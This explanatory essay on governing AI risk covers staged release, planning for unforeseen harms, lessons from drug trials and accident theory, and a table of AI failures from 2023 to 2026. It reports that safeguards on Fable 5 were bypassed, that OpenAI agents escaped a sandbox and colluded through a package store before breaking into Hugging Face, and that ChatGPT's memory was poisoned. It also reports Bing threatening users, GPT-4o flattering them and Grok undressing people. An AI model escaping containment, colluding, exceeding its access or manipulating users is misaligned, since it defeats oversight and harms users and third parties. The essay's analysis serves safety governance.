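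Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

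The new filter also blocks more harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledged. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* quotes a benchmarking group, BridgeMind, whose debugging score for the model fell from 86.2 to 25.9 because the filter kept passing tasks to the older model. Nobody has verified these scores. If they are roughly right, the restored model was much less useful to some customers than the original.

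Anthropic has since kept separate public and restricted versions. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a version for vetted organisations that has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In October the company also introduced three levels of access for security professionals (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Restricted access to the most dangerous abilities may therefore become permanent rather than a first stage before general release.

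### Learning from users

Supporters of gradual deployment argue that some faults appear only in real use, so a company that waited for perfect tests would never release its model and would learn little. In the month before Fable 5's launch, for example, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, yet people outside the company found a way around some of them within days. A gradual release also gives other people time to prepare. Mythos Preview's partners could look for flaws in their software before models of similar ability became common.

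Developers can also test safeguards on a weaker model first. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, it planned to test and improve new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off". But attackers have less reason to put effort into a weaker model, so safeguards that hold there may not hold on a stronger one.

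The main objection to staged release is that users bear the risk while the company gets the knowledge and the revenue. In the worked example, staging spares 2,970 people but still harms 70, who probably didn't know they were testing anything. Participants in a vaccine trial consent to it, and an independent board monitors their safety. During the COVID-19 pandemic, AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused trials after participants fell ill, even though the treatment might not have been the cause. When a company quietly moves 1% of its users to a new chatbot, those users haven't consented to a test, and no independent board monitors their safety.

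Releasing a product to a small group first can limit harm, because a fault that harms a few users there could harm thousands in a full release. Testing a shopping assistant this way doesn't require an independent board, but companies should still keep users informed. For a product that could do serious harm, a company can ask for volunteers, tell them what might go wrong, let them go back to the old version at any time, and promise in advance to compensate them for any harm.

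Releasing an AI model to volunteers first solves only part of the problem, because the model can also harm people who never agreed to use it. The 5,000 volunteers for the email agent can accept a risk to their own messages, but not on behalf of the people who write to them. Volunteers may also differ from later users. If the company keeps children and people in a mental health crisis out of the first stage, it protects them for a few weeks, but it may not discover a fault that mainly affects them until everyone has the model. It could let these groups in last, under closer monitoring, but it would first have to identify them, and many would rather not be identified.

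## How far planning can reach risks nobody foresaw

A sceptic can argue against all this preparation in three steps:

1. A plan protects people only from the risks on its list.
2. General-purpose AI systems cause some harms that are on nobody's list.
3. So planning cannot protect people from those harms.

Some safeguards work without anyone naming the harm, so the first premise is false as it stands. A fire door holds back a fire whatever started it. Similarly, a developer that limits an email agent to 20 messages an hour limits every harm that depends on sending a lot of email, including harms its staff never imagined. Access limits and off switches work in much the same way.

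Such safeguards still depend on a guess about how harm would spread. A message limit, for example, does not protect a user who slowly becomes dependent on the agent. OpenAI built its sandbox to contain whatever its agents might try, but in July 2026 the agents got out through software flaws that the company did not know about. A plan therefore protects people only from harms that pass through something the company controls. Spending on general safeguards is also hard to justify, since nobody can say which accident they will prevent.

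The second premise is probably true, but it doesn't include an estimate of how common such harms are. If they make up one in a hundred harms, better planning could prevent most of what goes wrong, but if they make up half, a developer should spend much more on recovery. Recovery also deserves more weight in the conclusion, because a developer that fails to prevent a harm can still reduce it by withdrawing the model quickly.

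### When nobody knows the odds

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across many similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to group with others. A business that faces only risk doesn't need to foresee individual events. As Knight pointed out, a business that knows every possible outcome and the probability of each can treat its losses as a fixed cost, as an insurer does with house fires. He also briefly mentioned occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement.

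Carpenter and colleagues think frontier AI has this last problem as well as ordinary uncertainty, because analysts cannot list the events whose probability they want to know. They compare this with medicine, where doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems needed to count such harms. Some AI harms may therefore be missing from the lists only because the field is young.

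Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, makes a related criticism of the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by level of risk. Fry argues that nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of a bad outcome for some AI technologies. The criticism is fair, but a regulator with limited staff still has to choose which systems to examine first, and even a rough ranking helps with that choice.

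Many economists and statisticians reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. They argue that an executive who decides whether to release a model acts as if disaster had some probability, and might as well state the number. Knight partly agreed, since he saw no practical difference between the two for a single decision, because people turn their opinions into odds anyway. Stating a probability works for a harm that someone can describe. For harms nobody has thought of, an executive can only group them as "something else" and guess their combined probability from how often surprises have happened before.

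Some of Knight's remedies don't require anyone to identify the harm in advance. He suggested grouping many uncertain ventures together, avoiding the most uncertain lines of business, and spreading losses over more people. He thought it better for two men to lose one eye each than for one man to lose both. An insurance pool that all frontier developers paid into could compensate the victims of an accident nobody had imagined, provided the policy was not limited to listed accidents, but spreading the loss would not prevent the accident.

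### Acting too early or too late

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. With AI, this dependence can develop within months. In April 2025, OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users. When it replaced the model with GPT-5 that August, so many users protested that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

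Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, calls this difficulty the "evidence dilemma", a term from that year's *International AI Safety Report*. Governments that act early may lock in weak rules, but if they wait for better evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime. Among other measures for public bodies, he proposes triggers agreed in advance, so that a certain pattern of incidents would automatically bring stricter access limits or suspend a system. He acknowledges that he has not tested the framework. Such triggers also cover only the patterns that someone has thought of beforehand.

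Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse and whose mistakes show up quickly. For an AI developer, that favours keeping a model on its own servers over publishing the weights.

Both halves of his dilemma can be overstated. OpenAI's staff had discussed flattery before the April update, so they did not have to see the harm happen to learn about it. Late control also works sometimes. Rich countries stopped making most of the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer about two decades after chemists identified the danger, although a large industry depended on them.

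David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, offers a different reply to the sceptic. He uses the term "anticipatory governance" for a society's capacity to manage new technologies while it still can. He argues that people build this capacity by exploring several possible futures, involving the public, and having social scientists work alongside engineers. He does not expect these activities to predict what will happen. A plan can still help with risks it does not list, because a team that has practised on ten imagined emergencies should be better at handling an eleventh, even one unlike the other ten.

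The philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained in 2007 that debating imagined futures can draw attention away from present problems. It is also hard to tell whether a company's capacity to respond has improved until an emergency happens. But some of that capacity can be measured, such as how long staff take to shut down every running copy of a model.

### Preventing harm or recovering from it

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer mainly by trying things, noticing errors and correcting them. He also argued that money spent on preventing imaginary dangers is not available for real ones. He accepted acting in advance where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, but otherwise preferred resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear.

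Suppose a company can afford either safeguards that prevent every harm on its list of foreseen harms or a rollback system that halves the damage from any harm, listed or not, but not both. The safeguards prevent more damage only if the listed harms account for more than half of the expected damage. Whether Wildavsky's advice is right therefore depends on how much of the expected damage comes from unforeseen harms.

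Learning from errors also depends on people surviving them. A company can learn from a chatbot that flatters its users, but perhaps not from a model that helps someone start a pandemic. The precautionary principle leads to different advice in such cases. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A decision-maker can follow this principle without knowing how likely the harm is, for instance by delaying the publication of a model's weights.

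The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle, applied strictly, would forbid every option, because every option carries some risk. Withholding a model that is good at medicine, for example, might also lead to deaths. Defenders usually answer by limiting the principle to irreversible harms and affordable measures, as the Rio Declaration does. This version rules out fewer releases, but people still disagree about which measures are affordable.

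Another complaint is that precaution produces false alarms. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that people had described as regulatory false alarms and judged that only four were. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not settled the question. They studied well-known disputes, so their findings don't show how often an ordinary engineer's worry is a false alarm.

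### Accidents in complex organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Normal Accidents* (1984) describes systems that are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators cannot follow, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. He thought that such a system would eventually have a serious accident however well people ran it. Extra safeguards may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. OpenAI's package store, a safeguard that the agents turned into a message board, is a good example.

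Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, answered that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and credited constant training and crews in which junior members can stop an operation. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) using near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. He found more support for Perrow, partly because some safety measures had created new dangers. But nobody has a good way to measure complexity or coupling beforehand, so after an accident it is easy to conclude that the system was complex and tightly coupled.

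Diana Vaughan, another sociologist, studied how people get used to warnings. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather, and all seven people on board died. Engineers had first seen hot gas damage a seal in 1981. The design did not allow for any such damage, but the shuttle had come back safely, so they accepted a little damage, and later somewhat more. The night before *Challenger*'s last flight, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, and it can happen without anyone breaking a rule. OpenAI's on-call staff may have done something similar when they let the ExploitGym run continue in June 2026.

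Vaughan's critics can fairly point out that every organisation doing something new tolerates anomalies, and that most are harmless. The dangerous ones are obvious only afterwards. A company can still adopt a rule that does not depend on telling them apart. For instance, if an anomaly happens a second time, work could stop until someone outside the team explains it.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke called plans for disasters that nobody knows how to manage "fantasy documents", because they reassure the public but don't work. For example, the oil companies' consortium in Alaska had promised to have equipment at a spill within about five hours. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, the barge that carried the equipment was out of service, and help took more than twice as long to arrive.

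Even a poor plan may be better than none, and people often learn something by writing it. Clarke also chose his cases from plans that looked absurd in retrospect. A regulator or auditor could tell working plans from fantasies by running unannounced drills. For example, they could tell a developer to withdraw a particular model within an hour, which would be easier to check than most clauses in a safety framework.

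Perrow's theory and Vaughan's suggest different remedies for AI. If most accidents come from interactions nobody could follow, developers should build simpler systems or fewer of them. But if most accidents follow warnings that people had stopped noticing, developers can do a great deal to prevent them by paying attention to such warnings.

### What drug trials catch and miss

Drug regulators have decades of records on what testing misses, and unlike AI regulators they can refuse approval. According to *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a drug goes through three phases of human trials before approval. The last column below applies the rule of three to the largest trial in each phase, taking "several hundred" as 300.

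| Phase | People | Length | Drugs that move on | Side effect that could still be this common after a clean trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% | 3 in 100 |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | 1 in 1,000 |

Together, these shares mean that only 6% or 7% of drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) combined 25 publications and estimated that about 9% won approval in the 2000s and 2010s. Several of these researchers belong to organisations that oppose animal testing, and they use the figure to argue against the practice, but their estimate is close to the FDA's.

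Drugs fail in trials more often because they don't work than because they are unsafe, but trials still keep many dangerous drugs off the market. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* reports that of 174 failures between phase 2 and the application for approval in 2013–2015 for which companies gave a reason, 52% were for lack of effect and 24% for safety.

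Downing and colleagues' 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA* gives the best-known figures on what drug trials miss. The researchers followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. In that time, 71 of the drugs (32%) had a total of 123 safety events, which were withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind) or public safety notices. For half of the affected drugs, the first event came more than 4.2 years after approval.

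Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and the rest were various kinds of warnings. Withdrawals were rare in Canada too, where 22 of the 528 drugs approved between 1990 and 2009 left the market, 19 of them for safety reasons, according to *How safe are new drugs?*. Regulators usually respond to a late discovery by informing doctors, so patients who need the drug can keep taking it.

The 32% may include new warnings about dangers that regulators already knew about, so it doesn't measure unforeseeable harm. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* found that, of 19 boxed warnings the FDA added to monoclonal antibodies after approval, 14 followed a milder warning about the same danger, typically by more than three years. In most of these cases, regulators already knew of the danger but learned late how serious it was.

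Downing and colleagues also looked for features that predicted safety events. These events were about 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval and 1.9 times as frequent for drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline. But they were less than half as frequent for drugs it reviewed in under 200 days, which may have been the easy cases. Joseph Ross, one of the researchers, said the accelerated approvals showed "the potential for compromising patient safety when drug evaluation is persistently sped up", according to The Hospitalist's *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs*. The researchers advised caution, since a study like this cannot show that haste caused the events.

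The FDA took at least one safety action on 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs (69%) that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. That percentage is higher than Downing and colleagues' figure, but the two are not comparable because most of the actions were ordinary label warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count.

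Drug trials are too small to catch rare harms and too short to catch slow ones. The Hospitalist reported that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, an earlier study of European approvals, found that trial sizes had grown only marginally since the late 1980s. More recently, *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) found that the median number of people who had taken a new drug before European approval fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards. For drugs against rare diseases, the median over the whole period was 333.

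For drugs that patients will take for years, an international guideline recommends testing on at least 1,000 people, with 300 taking the drug for six months and 100 for a year. Bouwman and colleagues note that the guideline includes no reason for those numbers. Drug regulators have used them since 1995, so AI developers are not the only ones relying on more or less arbitrary thresholds.

An AI developer can run a million trials in the time a hospital needs to recruit one patient, so it should find more of the rare faults. Drug companies can better detect harms that develop slowly, because they test on real patients for months, usually against a comparison group. AI developers mostly test on prompts, many of them invented. If AI harms took as long to discover as drug harms, users would have switched to another model well before anyone noticed the harms.

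### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, let users edit any picture on the site with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Many people replied to photographs of women, and in some cases children, by asking Grok to put the person in a bikini or remove their clothes. Grok often did, and posted the edited picture publicly under the original post.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The totals are rough because the group extrapolated them from a sample of 20,000 images. On 9 January X limited Grok's image feature to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in several other places opened investigations. On 14 January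 X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, and that users who made illegal content would face the consequences.

Almost none of this required foresight. Apps that undress people in photographs had been notorious for years, and xAI's own terms of use prohibited pornographic images of real people. In August 2025, a reporter at The Verge found that Grok's video tool produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. One employee could have tested the new feature in five minutes with an ordinary photograph of a person.

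A general safeguard would have helped even if xAI had never heard of such apps. X could have let people edit only pictures they had uploaded themselves. Some would still have uploaded other people's photographs, but Grok would not have offered edits under every picture on the site.

### Sorting the cases of 2023 to 2026

The table below sorts eight failures by what people knew beforehand. It leaves out the lawsuits over suicides and violence because no court has yet established what the companies knew. It also leaves out Google's break-ins of May 2026 because too little is public about their cause.

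| Case | What people knew beforehand | Class of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's chatbot insults and threatens users, February 2023 | A complaint on Microsoft's forum the previous November quoted similar replies | Known but not acted on, if Microsoft's staff read the complaint |
| Attackers plant false memories in ChatGPT, 2024 | Researchers had described attacks through hidden instructions since 2022 | A careful developer could have found it |
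| GPT-4o flatters its users, April 2025 | Staff had discussed the risk and some testers were uneasy, but no test covered it | Known but not acted on |
| Grok undresses people in photographs, January 2026 | xAI's own terms prohibited pornographic images of real people | Known but not acted on |
| Amazon's researchers get round Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | Anthropic had tested the safeguards against such attacks | Listed and tested for |
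| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission since late May | Known but not acted on |
| Anthropic's and Meta's models break into other organisations during tests, disclosed in July and August 2026 | A check of the test computers' settings would probably have revealed the fault | A careful developer could have found it |
| An OpenAI model in training reaches the internet, September 2026 | A check of the network settings might have revealed the fault | A careful developer could have found it |

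People knew about four of the eight dangers but did not act in time. A careful developer could probably have found another three, and the eighth was on the developer's list. Someone had already thought of each of the eight. Judging by these cases, Vaughan's account explains more AI accidents than Perrow's. The sceptic's second premise is probably true, but it explains very little of what has gone wrong so far.

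The message board in OpenAI's package store is the event most likely to have been a real surprise. Nothing suggests that anyone at the company expected the agents to cooperate in that way. But researchers had been writing for years about AI systems that might collude, and OpenAI had trained the prototype to work with other agents.

Another candidate for an unforeseen risk is the chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, which surprised many people in 2025. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, had asked in a 2023 journal editorial whether chatbots might do this to people prone to psychosis. A developer could have found the editorial, but would have had to pick it out from hundreds of other predictions equally plausible at the time.

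### Hindsight and missing cases

Warnings are easier to find once you know which accident they preceded. After a break-in, investigators search months of messages for anything related to it, and in a large company they will usually find something. Nobody does the same search for projects that went well. Suppose a developer's staff raise 200 concerns a year and four of them come before accidents. All four accidents had warnings, but a manager who expected nothing to come of each concern would have been right 98% of the time.

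That is a poor reason to ignore a concern that is quick to check. Investigating the 200 concerns at a day each would take one full-time employee less than a year, whereas stopping a training run for a week over each would add almost four years of delay. The count in the table therefore supports investigating more warnings, but it cannot show how many should have stopped a launch.

The results also depend on how broadly one describes each harm, as they would in a negligence case, because any accident can count as foreseen or unforeseen if the description is broad or narrow enough. For planning, the most useful description is only as specific as a safeguard needs. For example, a monitor that flags any contact with an unapproved address works whatever the agent's reason for making contact.

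Selection bias is a more serious problem. The table includes only harms that someone noticed, connected to an AI system and made public. Companies publish some accidents because a victim or a journalist finds out first, which favours break-ins and offensive pictures over subtle harms. The table also leaves out successes. OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authority and withheld the model, and there may be many similar decisions that outsiders never hear about. If so, developers handle the risks on their lists better than a table of failures suggests.

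The risks most likely to be missing from the table are those nobody has thought of. A similar table of harms from refrigerators, made in 1960, would have listed leaks, fires and trapped children, but not damage to the ozone layer. Some harms may also not have appeared yet. ChatGPT turned four in November 2026, and the median time to the first safety event among the affected drugs in Downing's study was slightly longer. Even if the eight cases were a random sample, finding no unforeseen harm among them would be consistent with a true share of up to 31%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

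A developer could reduce the hindsight problem with a blind comparison. It would take the internal records from the month before each of ten accidents, mix them with records from 90 projects that went well, and remove anything that reveals the outcome. Experienced reviewers would try to pick out the ten. If they found eight with only a few false alarms, the warnings would have been clear enough to act on. Results no better than chance would give the company less reason to blame its staff for missing the warnings. No public evidence suggests that any developer has tried this, although OpenAI and Anthropic probably have enough records to begin.
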